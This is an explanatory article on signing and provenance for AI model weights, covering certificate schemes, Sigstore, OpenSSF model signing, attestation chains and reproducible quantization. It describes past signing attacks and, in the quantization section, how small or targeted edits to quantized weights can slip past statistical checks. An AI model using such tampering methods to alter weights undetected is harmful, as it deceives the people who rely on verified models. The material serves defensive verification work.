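# Code signing and cryptographic provenance for AI models

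## How code signing works and how it has failed

Code signing attaches a digital signature to a program so that anyone who receives it can check who released it and whether it has changed since. It dates from the mid-1990s, when browsers began to download and run code from the web. Windows, macOS, phone app stores and Linux package managers now depend on some form of it. Since 2025, publishers of AI models have begun to sign their releases with the same methods.

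Model publishers mostly release weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine what a model does. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during or after training. Model hubs, such as Hugging Face or NVIDIA's NGC Catalog, are sites that store models and distribute them to anyone who wants to run them. Downloading a model from a hub carries much the same risk as downloading a program, because the file has passed through servers and networks outside the publisher's control, and a small alteration leaves no visible trace.

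### Digests, keys and certificates

Signing begins with a digest, a short fixed-length value that a hash function computes from a file. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a 32-byte digest from a file of any size. Changing any byte of the file changes the digest, and nobody has published two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, so signing the digest can take the place of signing the whole file. A large model's weights can run to hundreds of gigabytes, but the signature only needs to cover those 32 bytes.

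The publisher also generates a pair of keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The publisher uses the private key to compute a signature from the digest. To check the signature, the recipient computes the digest of the copy they received and runs a verification procedure on that digest, the signature and the public key. The procedure succeeds only if the matching private key produced this signature for this digest. Knowing the public key does not help a forger, provided the underlying mathematics is sound.

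A valid signature doesn't show who owns the key. An impostor can generate a key pair in well under a second and put any company's name on it. To address this, certificate authorities issue certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a named party. As Kim, Kwon and Dumitras explain in *Certified Malware* (2017), the authority may itself hold a certificate from another authority, and the chain has to end in a root certificate that the user's system already trusts. Any authority in the system can issue a certificate for any publisher, so users have to rely on all of them, including the least careful.

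Many projects publish only a checksum, a digest listed on the download page. Users can check that a file matches the listed value, but someone who takes over the page can replace both. Lockfiles, in which a software project records the digests of the packages it uses, have the same limit. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, points out that a matching digest shows the bytes have not changed since the project recorded them, but cannot show "whether they were ever the right bytes". A signature ties the digest to a party, and an intruder who breaks into the download server does not automatically get that party's private key. This helps only if the user knows from another source which key or name to expect. A public key posted beside the file gives no more protection than a checksum, because an intruder who controls the page can replace the key too.

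The protection a signature gives also depends on who signed. Some package registries, the sites where programmers download software components, sign every file they host. This protects against a tampered mirror, but a release uploaded with a stolen access token gets the same signature as a genuine one (Nesbitt 2026, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*).

### The traditional design: Authenticode

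Authenticode, Microsoft's standard for signing Windows programs, is a clear example of the older approach. A publisher proves its identity to a commercial certificate authority and receives a certificate that is typically valid for a year or longer. During that time, the publisher signs its releases with a single private key, which it must protect. The signature, digest and certificate chain ship with the program. When the program asks for elevated privileges, Windows checks the signature and shows the user the publisher's name.

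Programs often stay in use long after the certificate used to sign them has expired. To keep the signature valid, the publisher sends a digest to a time-stamping authority, which adds the current time and signs the result. A verifier can then accept the signature years later, because the timestamp is evidence that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid.

Under this arrangement, malware signed with a stolen certificate and timestamped during the valid period keeps passing the check after the certificate expires, until the authority revokes it. The authority reports the revocation in a published list or in response to a query from a user's machine. It must also choose a revocation date. Signatures timestamped before that date stay valid and later ones fail, which works well if the authority knows when the theft took place, but often it doesn't. A date set too late leaves some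 of the malware valid, while a date set back to the day of issue also invalidates every legitimate program the publisher signed with the certificate.

Certificate authorities have handled revocation badly. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) found that wrongly set dates left signed malware valid after revocation, and that some machines did not receive news of revocations and went on trusting the certificates. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected about 3.2 million signed malicious Windows files and found that authorities had revoked only 17.56% of the certificates that had signed malware. In some cases authorities had trouble revoking certificates because the certificates they used to sign revocation notices were no longer valid.

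Authenticode is also hard for outsiders to monitor. As Kim and colleagues noted in *Certified Malware*, there is no official list of the certificates in use or the authorities that issue them. A company therefore has no register to check for fraudulent certificates in its name, and researchers mostly learn of such certificates from malware they have caught. Authenticode certificates are sold on an underground market, where Kozák, Gates and colleagues (2018) investigated four leading vendors for *Issued for Abuse*.

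### Short-lived certificates and public logs: Sigstore

Sigstore, an open-source project, removes the need for a long-lived private key. *No, not RSA-2048*, a December 2026 article from Chainguard, a company that secures open-source software, describes it as the standard open-source system for signing this way. The signer logs in with an existing identity, such as an email account or an automated build workflow on a site like GitHub, and receives a login token. The signer's software generates a fresh key pair and presents the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio issues a certificate that binds the new public key to the login identity and expires after roughly ten minutes. The software signs the file and then discards the private key so that it can't be stolen later.

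The software usually also records the signature in Rekor, a transparency log, which is a public, append-only record of signing events. The log does not stop anyone from misusing an identity, but the identity's owner can check the log for signatures they did not make.

Websites' certificates have had logs of this type for years, and a case from October 2026 shows how they are used. In *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, Helme (2026) recovered private keys belonging to the certificate authority eMudhra, including the numbers 4, 56 and 115. Anyone who had noticed could have issued certificates in eMudhra's name. *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the Chrome team found no rogue certificates in the public logs. Such a search covers only certificates that somebody has logged,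 but Authenticode has no comparable logs to search.

Verification in Sigstore involves more steps than in the traditional design, since the certificate has nearly always expired by the time anyone checks it. The verifier has to establish that:

- the signature matches the file's digest and the public key in the certificate;
- the certificate comes from Fulcio;
- a log entry or a timestamp places the signature inside the ten-minute window;
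- the identity in the certificate is the one the user expected.

The last check is easy to neglect. Anyone with an email account can obtain a genuine Sigstore certificate, so a user learns very little about a file by confirming that its signature is valid without checking whose identity it is. The login also becomes the secret an attacker would want to steal. As Nesbitt observes, when a project publishes through an automated workflow, the workflow's identity is the publishing credential. An attacker who controls the workflow can therefore publish a malicious release.

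### Stolen keys

The computer worm Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, included device drivers with valid signatures, made using keys stolen from two Taiwanese semiconductor companies located near each other. The certificates were genuine and the cryptography worked as designed, so the signatures helped the worm get past antivirus programs and Windows' own protections.

Kim and colleagues studied how common this was outside state-sponsored attacks. From Symantec's antivirus reports on 1,053,114 signed malicious files, they selected certificates that looked likely to be abusive and examined a smaller set closely. They identified 72 certificates that were probably compromised. Eight publishers confirmed the abuse, and five of them had not known about it. The researchers also found 27 certificates that authorities had issued to criminals impersonating legitimate companies. The earliest signed malware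 in the data dated from 2003, well before Stuxnet. The researchers estimated that 80% of the abusive certificates remained a threat for more than 5.6 years after their first use on malware.

These counts come from a small sample. Security Affairs' *Malware signed with stolen Digital code-signing certificates continues to bypass security software* reports 325 signed samples, of which 189 had valid signatures. The newer study by Zhao and colleagues is far larger, but it does not establish how often keys are stolen. The researchers attributed 284 certificates to stolen keys or hijacked signing machines. They could not assign 22,650 of the 23,252 abused certificates from public authorities to any specific kind of abuse, so the figure of 284 is best read as a minimum.

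Since June 2023, the industry's rules have required publishers to keep code-signing keys in tamper-resistant hardware. This makes a key much harder to copy but does little against an intruder who controls the machine that sends files to the hardware for signing.

### Compromised builds

An attacker who can insert code before the signing step doesn't need the key, because the publisher signs the result as part of a normal release. Kim and colleagues traced a malware family that worked this way on a small scale. It infected developers' computers and copied itself into the programs they compiled and signed there. Its variants could spread from 180 developer machines to 93,016 others.

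The best-known attack of this type was on SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, and came to light in 2020. The intruders compromised the company's build server, the machine that turns source code into the finished product. Nesbitt points out that more signatures from the same place would not have helped, because any key the build step used would also have been on the compromised machine. The remedy Nesbitt describes is to require two independent parties to build the same source and to accept the product only if their outputs match. An intruder would then have to compromise both builders in the same way.

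Newer tools have not removed the problem. In December 2024 attackers compromised Ultralytics, a Python software project. The first malicious releases came from the project's own release workflow and carried valid attestations, which are signed statements about how a file was produced. A user who checked those attestations before installing would have found nothing wrong. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a leaked access token, and those files had no attestations. Nesbitt recounts that the missing attestations helped investigators sort the releases afterwards.

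### Faulty checking

A signature protects only those who verify it correctly. In the simplest abuse of Authenticode, an attacker copies the signature from a legitimate program onto malware. The copied signature does not match the malware's digest, so any competent check will show that it is invalid. Kim and colleagues nevertheless found that copied signatures could cause 34 antivirus products to stop detecting known malware. Such signatures made up 31.1% of the malware signatures in their study.

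The flaw that Chainguard disclosed in Sigstore on December 3, 2026 was far subtler. It concerned Ed25519, a common signature algorithm in which a public key is a point A on a particular curve. A signature consists of another point, R, and a number, S. The verifier hashes R, A and the message together to obtain a number k, and accepts the signature if

S·B = R + k·A,

where B is a fixed point that everyone knows. The message enters this equation only through k. The curve also has an identity point, which behaves like zero: multiplying it by any number gives the identity point again. If A is the identity point, the term k·A vanishes and the message drops out of the equation. Setting S = 1 and R = B then satisfies the check for every possible message. An advisory from RustSec, a database of security flaws in software written in the language Rust, gives the same derivation for an unrelated library.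 Honest key generation never produces such a key, and a careful verifier rejects it. Sigstore accepted it.

On its own this would have done limited damage, because the certificate for the bad key still expired after ten minutes. But in Sigstore a timestamp from a time-stamping authority covers the signature, and here the signature was the same 64 bytes for every file. An attacker with one stolen login token could obtain a certificate for the identity point and have the fixed signature timestamped within the ten minutes. The attacker could then use the same certificate, signature and timestamp to sign any file in the victim's name at any later date.

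Chainguard found the flaw with an AI-driven testing system. The company says neither the treatment of the key nor the design of the timestamps was broken on its own, so tools that examine one code base at a time miss the flaw. Chainguard reported it on November 22, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes for the Go, Rust and Python versions the same day.

Debian's *CVE-2026-22703* describes another flaw that weakened the log's protection. Before versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4, Cosign, a widely used Sigstore verification tool, could accept a signature accompanied by a log entry for a different file. An attacker still needed a compromised key or identity, but could then sign a file without leaving a relevant entry in the log, so the identity's owner could not have discovered the misuse by checking the log.

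### Weakened algorithms

All of this assumes that digests and signatures are as hard to forge as their designers intended, which has not always been true. The makers of the Flame malware, which researchers discovered in 2012, disguised it as a file from Windows Update. They did this by constructing two different inputs with the same digest under MD5, an older hash function, so that a signature on one was also valid for the other. Microsoft stopped accepting MD5 certificates in 2013.

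The signature algorithm can also be broken even when the hash function is secure. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on a weakened version of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme intended to resist quantum computers. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the attack runs in a few hours, recovers private keys and signs messages of the attacker's choice. Anyone can therefore easily confirm the attack by running the code and checking whether the forged signatures pass verification.

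On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The statement describes the weaknesses as mathematical and says they pose no immediate threat to the public. They do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. The statement names no algorithms, so the weaknesses may lie in encryption, signatures or both. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027.

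Code signatures have to remain trustworthy for as long as people use the signed files. If any signing algorithm is broken, publishers must sign their old releases again with a new one, and verifiers must stop accepting the old signatures. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the US National Security Agency's advisory of December 2 urged operators of national security systems to switch sooner and to build "crypto-agility", the ability to replace one algorithm with another.

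When the algorithms are sound and the verifier performs every check, a valid signature shows only that whoever controlled the key or identity at the time signed these bytes. This was true of the Stuxnet drivers, which were signed with stolen keys, and of the first malicious Ultralytics releases.

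## How a model is signed and checked

A model usually ships as a folder, whereas a program often ships as one file. The weights may fill several large files. The folder also contains a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model works on, and a configuration file, which the software needs to assemble the weights correctly. Changing any of these can alter the model's behavior. Hubs may also hold the same weights in several formats, though a given user needs only one.

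The usual ways of signing software don't work well for such a folder. A publisher could sign everything as one archive, as operating system makers do with installation images. But Red Hat explains in *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) that anyone who wants a single file must then download the whole archive to check it. Installation images rarely exceed about 6 GB, while a large model's weights can take up many times that. If the publisher instead signs each file separately, someone could combine the weights from one release with the tokenizer from another, and every signature would still be valid.

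In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a tool that signs the folder as a unit. Its developers came from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, among others. That June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the tool's signature format, OMS, as an open standard.

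### From files to signature

The tool builds an OMS signature as follows:

1. It hashes every file in the model's folder, typically with SHA-256.
2. It lists the path and digest of each file in a manifest.
3. It writes the manifest as an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about files.
4. It signs the statement and puts statement and signature together in an envelope.
5. It adds what a verifier will need, such as a certificate or a log entry, and saves the result as a separate file.

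The signature is stored in its own file, so signing doesn't change the model's files. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends this in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). Putting the signature inside the model would require adapting every model format, and the number of formats keeps growing. If the publisher later updates the configuration file, the publisher has to sign again, but only a short manifest in which the other files' digests are unchanged. The Coalition also suggests combining the digests into one root digest, so that other documents can refer to the whole model with a single value.

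By default the tool signs through Sigstore, which Google (2025) favors because the average developer would rather not manage keys or replace stolen ones. A publisher can instead use a self-signed certificate, a bare key pair, or a certificate from its own certificate authority if it has one. The private key can also stay on a hardware device, according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025). Only signing through Sigstore creates an entry in a transparency log.

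### What happens when one byte changes

Suppose a publisher signs a model made up of four files. Someone who controls a download mirror then changes one byte of the configuration file, so that token 3 marks the end of an answer instead of token 2. The table compares the digests in the signed manifest with those a recipient computes. The digests are invented and shortened, since a real SHA-256 digest has 64 hexadecimal characters.

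| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest of the recipient's copy |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | 7d1e…c409 | e35b…128f |
| tokenizer.json | 40aa…9b17 | 40aa…9b17 |
| weights-1.safetensors | b86c…03d2 | b86c…03d2 |
| weights-2.safetensors | 1f97…5ae0 | 1f97…5ae0 |

The tool first checks the signature on the statement, which succeeds because nobody has touched the signature file. It then hashes the four files on the recipient's disk and compares each digest with the manifest. Three match and the configuration file does not, so the tool rejects the model, even though the weights are intact.

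The attacker could also edit the manifest and enter the new digest for the configuration file. All four digests would then match, but the publisher's signature would no longer match the statement, so the first step would fail. The attacker's only remaining option is to sign the edited manifest with a different key. The signature would then be mathematically valid and every file would match the manifest, so the only thing wrong would be the signer's identity.

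For this reason, the user has to tell the tool whose signature to expect. According to Sigstore's programmer documentation, *model_signing*, the tool has default settings for hashing and signing but none for verification, because no sensible default exists. For a Sigstore signature, the user gives the signer's identity and the login provider that confirmed it. For IBM's signed Granite models, for example, the command in IBM's *Signature verification* specifies the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and IBM's own login service. If an automated workflow signed the model, the identity is that workflow's address. For a signature made with a bare key, the user supplies the public key.

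Red Hat tested a cruder change by signing a Granite model's folder, checking it successfully, and then deleting the configuration file. The second check failed with the message "Signature mismatch". This wording was misleading, because the signature was sound and the folder had changed. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the tool's change history, version 1.1.0 added details about the cause to this error.

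Version 1.0 had a more serious fault. When a check failed, the command-line tool also printed that verification had passed, and it returned the code that signals success to other programs. An automated pipeline that relied on this code would have deployed the altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed this.

### Extra and ignored files

By default, the tool leaves Git's files out of the manifest. Git is the version-control system that many publishers use to distribute models. The signer can exclude other files too, and an example in the documentation excludes README.md. Since version 1.1.0, the signature has listed the files the signer excluded, and the tool can skip them automatically during a check. Anyone can change those files without making the check fail. This would do little harm with a README but could do a lot with a script that runs when the model loads, so a careful user should also look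 at which files the signer excluded.

Version 1.1.0 of the tool added an option to ignore files that are in the folder but missing from the manifest, which implies that such files otherwise make the check fail. IBM likewise tells users to confirm, before they start, that they have not added any files. Ignoring extra files is less safe because an attacker who cannot alter a signed file may be able to add a new one, such as a second copy of the weights in another format, and the loading software might use it instead of the original.

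Strict checking makes it awkward to add signed claims about a model after its release, because each new file in the folder makes the original check fail. Bean (2025), in *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures*, proposed leaving signature and claims files out of the manifest by default. The proposal has been on hold since April 2026, pending a more general rule on exclusions.

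### The cost of hashing

Nearly all the work of signing a model is hashing its files. Signing the manifest takes very little time because the manifest is short. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows a 131.43 GB package of Meta's Llama 3.1 model in the NGC Catalog. At an assumed 1 GB per second, hashing it would take about 131 seconds. Eight workers in perfect parallel would take about 16 seconds if the disk could deliver 8 GB per second.

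Downloading the same package over a one-gigabit connection takes more than 17 minutes, so a single check afterwards adds little time by comparison. The time matters more to a company that loads the model on many machines and wants to check it every time.

Each step of SHA-256 needs the result of the one before, so only one worker at a time can hash a file. To let several workers share a large file, the tool can split it into shards, 1 GB each by default, and list a digest for each shard.

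*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moves the hashing to the graphics processor (GPU), where the model will run anyway. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and gives each block to a separate GPU thread to hash. It then hashes the resulting digests in pairs, repeating until one digest remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets a very large number of threads work at the same time.

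A model's layers are usually scattered across GPU memory. One version of Sentry copies them into a single block before hashing them, which doubles the memory the model needs. A faster version uses a lookup table to find each layer and hashes it in place. For GPT2-XL, the largest model in the tests at 8.6 GB, the faster version needed only 54 MB of extra memory.

On the main test GPU, the in-place version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as hashing on an ordinary processor (CPU). The 269 figure is for SHA3, a newer hash function. With SHA-256, the gain was smaller, between 1.1 and 30 times across all versions of Sentry, because modern CPUs have special instructions for that function. An A100, a GPU built for data centers, hashed GPT2-XL with SHA-256 about 52 times as fast as the CPU.

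The CPU took up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, depending on the hash function. The slowest time works out to roughly 0.33 GB per second, a third of the rate assumed above. At that speed, the Llama package would take more than six and a half minutes.

The OMS tool reads the files from disk to hash them, and the software that runs the model then reads them again, so an intruder could swap a file between the two reads. Sentry also closes this gap by hashing the copy already in GPU memory.

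The results may not carry over to the largest current models. The Llama package is about 15 times the size of GPT2-XL and would not fit in the main test GPU's 48 GB of memory. Sentry supports only NVIDIA GPUs. Its digests also differ from those in an OMS manifest, because Sentry hashes layers in memory as a tree, while OMS hashes files or shards, so a publisher would have to sign both sets.

### Who signs

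NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in the NGC Catalog since March 2025, shortly before version 1.0 of the tool came out. It signs each model just before publication, as part of its normal release process. The catalog marks signed models with a badge, and users can check the signatures themselves with the open-source tool. NVIDIA signed the Llama 3.1 package, although Meta trained the model. The signature therefore shows that NVIDIA published these files, but not whether the weights are the ones Meta released.

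Users who follow NVIDIA's instructions also download the certificate from the same catalog service that supplies the model and the signature. An intruder who controlled that service could replace all three.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's model hub, in which the hub does the signing. Authors upload their models as usual. The hub obtains a short-lived Sigstore certificate in the uploader's name, signs the model, stores the signature next to it and displays the result of the check. Authors have to do almost nothing extra, which may matter more for adoption than any feature of the format. The prototype has the same weakness that Nesbitt described for package registries, which is that anyone who steals an account can get a valid signature. Users would also have to trust the hub both to confirm identities and to sign models.

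Hugging Face had made less progress when the tool came out. In April 2025 Red Hat listed integration with the hub among its hopes. Publishers can distribute signatures without a hub's support, since a signature is an ordinary file that they can store in the same repository as the model. IBM distributes its Granite signatures this way, although it still calls model signing an experimental feature.

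Voluntary signing was rare before OMS existed, judging by older counts of signed commits, which are individual changes to a repository signed by their author. Jiang and colleagues (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or about 0.2%. Schorlemmer and colleagues (2024) counted about 1,240 signed commits among 2.02 million on Hugging Face in 2023, and only 296 of those signatures verified. On Maven Central, a Java software registry that requires signatures, 97.1% of artifacts were signed.

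The two rates are not strictly comparable, because a commit may change only a line of documentation, while an artifact is something people download and run. Java publishers may also have had better tools and more practice. Still, the rates differ by a factor of more than a thousand, and the registry's signing requirement is the most likely explanation. Few publishers sign when signing is optional, and nearly all do when it is required. NVIDIA's catalog fits this pattern, because signing is part of publishing there too.

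A rule requiring signatures guarantees only that a signature is present. About three-quarters of the signed commits on Hugging Face failed verification, so a hub with such a rule would also need to check the signatures when a model is uploaded.

### When to check

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking it each time someone uses it, in particular when the model reaches a hub, when a team selects it for deployment, and when someone uses it as the starting point for another model. The Coalition for Secure AI adds that users should check right after downloading and, ideally, again just before the software loads the model into memory.

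Each check covers a different stage. The hub's check can reveal changes made before the model reached the hub, and it lets the hub reject a folder containing files the manifest doesn't list. The user's check after download also covers changes made at the hub or during the download. The last check, before loading, covers the time the model has spent in the user's storage, which can be months. Gan and Ghodsi argue for this last check by citing an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, who sabotaged the company's internal models.

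All of these checks can detect only changes made after signing. If the publisher signs at upload, an insider can alter the weights after training but before the upload, and the signature will cover the altered version. The Coalition therefore advises signing as early as possible and adding a second signature at publication. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes building the tool into training software such as PyTorch, so that the ordinary command for saving a model would also sign it.

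In most settings the user has to remember to run the check. NVIDIA's NIM, packaged software for running models, automatically compares the files it downloads with stored checksums, but the user has to check the signature. Under the procedure in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the user looks up which version of the model NIM uses, downloads that version with its signature and certificate, and runs the tool. The user therefore checks a separate download, not the files that NIM fetched.

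Companies that run models on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing software across many machines, can automate the check. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on, still at an early test stage, that runs the OMS tool before a program starts and blocks the program if the model fails the check. The administrator sets the expected signer in advance. The add-on checks only programs that have a particular label when Kubernetes creates them, so a program created without the label starts with whatever model is on the disk.

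## Linking weights to their data, training and conversions

NVIDIA's signature on the Llama 3.1 package does not link the files to Meta's original weights or training data. A publisher can record such links in signed attestations.

### Attestations and the claims they make

An attestation has four parts: the digest of the file it describes, the type of claim, the claim itself, and a signature covering the other three. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry framework for securing how companies build and release software. SLSA's *Software attestations* contrasts attestations with ordinary code signing, where a signature could mean that the signer made the file or tested it. The signer and verifier therefore have to agree on the meaning beforehand, and each further meaning needs its own key. An attestation states the claim explicitly, so one key can be used for any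 number of claims.

The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes three kinds of claim about a model:

- An integrity claim gives the model's digest. An OMS manifest makes this kind of claim.
- A provenance claim names the process that produced the model and the inputs to that process.
- A property claim covers something else about the model, such as its score on a benchmark.

The Coalition also describes three levels of maturity. At level 1, the publisher signs the model as a single opaque object. At level 2, signatures also link the model to the models and datasets behind it. At level 3, structured attestations describe the model's properties and how the publisher made it, and the user's software automatically checks them against rules. A company could, for example, refuse any model whose training data is not on an approved list. A plain OMS signature reaches level 1. In September 2025 the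 Coalition wrote that the signing tool's developers aimed to support provenance attestations in later releases.

### A chain from dataset to quantized file

Many users run quantized models, which store their weights at lower precision to use less memory. Quantization produces new files with new digests, so the original publisher's signature no longer matches. A chain of attestations can link the new files to the signed originals. The digests in this example are invented and shortened, and real attestations would also list code and settings.

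| File | Digest | Input listed in its attestation | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training dataset | 52ab…e7c1 | none | AI lab's data team |
| Final checkpoint | 9c04…1d3a | 52ab…e7c1 | AI lab's training system |
| Released weights | e81f…6620 | 9c04…1d3a | AI lab's release team |
| Quantized file | 37d0…b2f8 | e81f…6620 | Volunteer on Hugging Face |

A user who downloads the quantized file computes its digest, 37d0…b2f8, and looks for an attestation for that digest. After checking the signature, the user reads the input file's digest, e81f…6620, from the attestation and repeats the search with it, continuing back to the dataset. If someone swapped the checkpoint before release, the digests would stop matching at that point. Each attestation has its own signer, and the user has to decide whether to trust each one.

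*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes hashing each document in a dataset and combining the digests in a Merkle tree, so that one signed value covers the whole dataset, which can contain millions of documents. The publisher can then prove that a particular document is in the dataset without revealing the rest. Proving that a document is absent is much harder with this kind of tree.

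In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies published guidance, *AI Data Security*, that advises organizations to sign original datasets with quantum-resistant signatures and to have whoever revises a dataset sign the revision.

### What the existing formats record

SLSA's provenance format records the output's digest, the build's type, parameters and inputs, and the platform that ran it. The format was designed for software, but a lab could list a dataset and an earlier checkpoint as inputs. The list of inputs may be incomplete even at the highest build level, and the verifier has to trust the platform to record the build truthfully. SLSA also does not address organizations that intentionally produce malicious software.

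CycloneDX ML-BOM is a bill of materials that lists a model's components and datasets. Sharif points out that it documents a model's history but does not cryptographically verify that history.

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) describe Atlas, a system from Intel that collects records automatically during training. Atlas hashes every input and output and tracks changes to the weights and settings. Each signed record includes the digests of its inputs' records, which ties it to particular earlier records as well as particular files. In preliminary tests, which included fine-tuning the small language model BERT, Atlas added less than 8% overhead to training.

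Sharif's proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, but it has no official standing there. It defines separate records for training data, weights, quantization and deployment, each containing the digest of the one before. The quantization record lists the digests of the original weights, the quantized file and the conversion tool, along with the error that quantization introduced in each layer.

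The draft's sample record for training data includes a field stating that all the data is licensed, and another stating that screening flagged no poisoned documents. A lab could sign both statements even if they were false. The Coalition for Secure AI says users should trust a signer less after catching it in a false claim. The signature makes it hard for the signer to deny having made the claim, but someone first has to find out that it is false.

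### Repeating a conversion

The most direct test is to repeat the step from its stated inputs and check whether the output is identical, byte for byte. The Debian project, which maintains a version of Linux, tests its software packages this way, building each one twice in deliberately different environments and comparing the results. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that more than 96% of packages in one Debian release come out identical. Anyone can therefore rebuild those packages and check that Debian's copies match the source code.

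Liu and Tsai investigated whether users could check quantized models the same way. If the volunteer in the table signs the quantized file, the signature shows who published it, but a volunteer who altered the weights during the conversion could produce an equally valid signature. Naming the lab's signed weights as the input proves little, because the volunteer writes that entry too. Someone else has to repeat the conversion and compare digests to establish that the file came faithfully from the original.

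The researchers studied GGUF, a format for running models on personal computers with software such as llama.cpp. Its common variants divide the weights into small blocks. The quantizer stores a scale for each block and a short code for each weight, so that multiplying the two gives roughly the original value. It searches for the scale that produces the smallest error. Many publishers also supply an importance matrix, which contains statistics from running the model on sample text, so that the search prioritizes the weights that matter most.

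In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, 198 of which contained model weights. None of the 198 recorded enough to repeat the conversion exactly, because they all lacked a full record of the build environment, such as the compiler and the type of processor. GGUF has no field for this information, so the omission reflects the format as much as the publishers, although 19 repositories named the version of llama.cpp in their descriptions. The source weights and any importance matrix were obtainable for 148 repositories, or for 111 if the repository itself had to contain the full-precision weights.

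A missing record doesn't make a file impossible to reproduce, since a verifier can try likely settings until the digests match. The researchers tested how far this goes on four repositories from one unusually open publisher, with two quantized files from each. Following the published descriptions reproduced only one of the eight files. They then added two settings that the descriptions omitted:

- **The precision of each part of the model.** The label "Q4_K_M" suggests a standard recipe, but the publisher had kept some parts at higher precision.
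- **Floating-point contraction.** This compiler setting determines whether the processor rounds once or twice when it computes a·b + c.

With both settings, seven of the eight files matched on x86 processors, the type in most PCs, and five on arm64, the type in recent Macs. The file that failed on both came from an older version of llama.cpp that tailors the program to the processor of the machine that builds it. The other two failures on arm64 were harmless, because in each, part of the model contained blocks of zeros that the two processor types store as different bytes with the same value. The comparison covered the weights but not the files' metadata, where the quantizer records details such as local file paths.

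With three significant digits, contraction changes the result of 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. A processor that rounds it to 5.61 before subtracting gets 0.01, while one that rounds only at the end gets 0.0088. In the quantizer, such small differences can make the search choose a different scale, which changes the stored codes.

Liu and Tsai quantized a single model on an Apple M4 and an x86 machine. With default settings, the two machines produced different files for three of four quantization formats. With contraction turned off, the files matched for all four. Liu and Tsai also tested the effect on quality, for one model in one format, using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Turning contraction off raised perplexity from 10.744 to 10.750, or about 0.06%, which is too small to distinguish from chance. As of September 2026, llama.cpp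 had not turned contraction off by default.

The importance matrix was another obstacle. When the researchers recomputed it from the same model and text, none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly. The entries typically differed by about 0.005%, yet using the new matrix changed 141 of the 335 parts of the quantized model. Publishers therefore have to supply the original matrix and include its digest in the attestation.

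Accepting a near match leaves room for tampering, because the verifier has to allow for legitimate differences between machines. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, an attacker could shift about two million by one step each without exceeding the variation that the researchers' statistical test had to allow. A more targeted attack edited the weights for a single token and made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". It evaded all three statistical tests the researchers tried. Limits on the error in each layer, such as those in Sharif's draft, are open to the same kind of attack.

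Checking a random sample of blocks saves little. If an attacker has altered m of N blocks, a verifier who checks k at random finds at least one altered block with a probability of at least

1 − e^(−km/N).

A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If 100 of them are altered, the verifier needs about 810,000 checks under this formula for a 95% chance of detection. The verifier would usually have to download the full original weights anyway to confirm that they match the signed digest.

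Liu and Tsai instead propose that quantizers sign a list of all inputs and settings. Independent parties would repeat the conversion and publish the results in a transparency log, so ordinary users would not have to repeat it themselves. The chain can also extend back to the original developer's checkpoint, from which Liu and Tsai exactly reproduced the full-precision GGUF file for one model.

Debian's 96% isn't directly comparable with the result of 0 in 198, because it measures whether builds come out the same, not whether publishers disclosed enough for anyone to try reproducing their files. The trial suggests that newer quantized files could become almost as reproducible as Debian's packages if publishers recorded a few more details. But many differences between software builds are incidental, such as timestamps, and Debian can standardize them. In quantization the differences are in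 the weights themselves, so publishers have to control or record the calculation that produces them.

### Hardware attestation

Repeating a step requires its inputs, which companies often keep secret, and repeating a whole training run costs about as much as the original. Hardware attestation replaces the repetition with evidence from the chip that did the computation. The processor runs the program in a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the machine's other software cannot read or change. It hashes the program during loading and signs the digest with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The verifier checks this signature and compares the digest with that of a program it has already reviewed. If the program also records the digests of its inputs and outputs, the verifier has evidence that this program turned those inputs into those outputs.

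Atlas signs its training records inside such an environment. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a more detailed check, in which each record includes digests of the weights before and after an update. The verifier confirms that the hardware ran a known program, that each update started from the weights the previous one produced, and that the digest of the final weights appears in the record.

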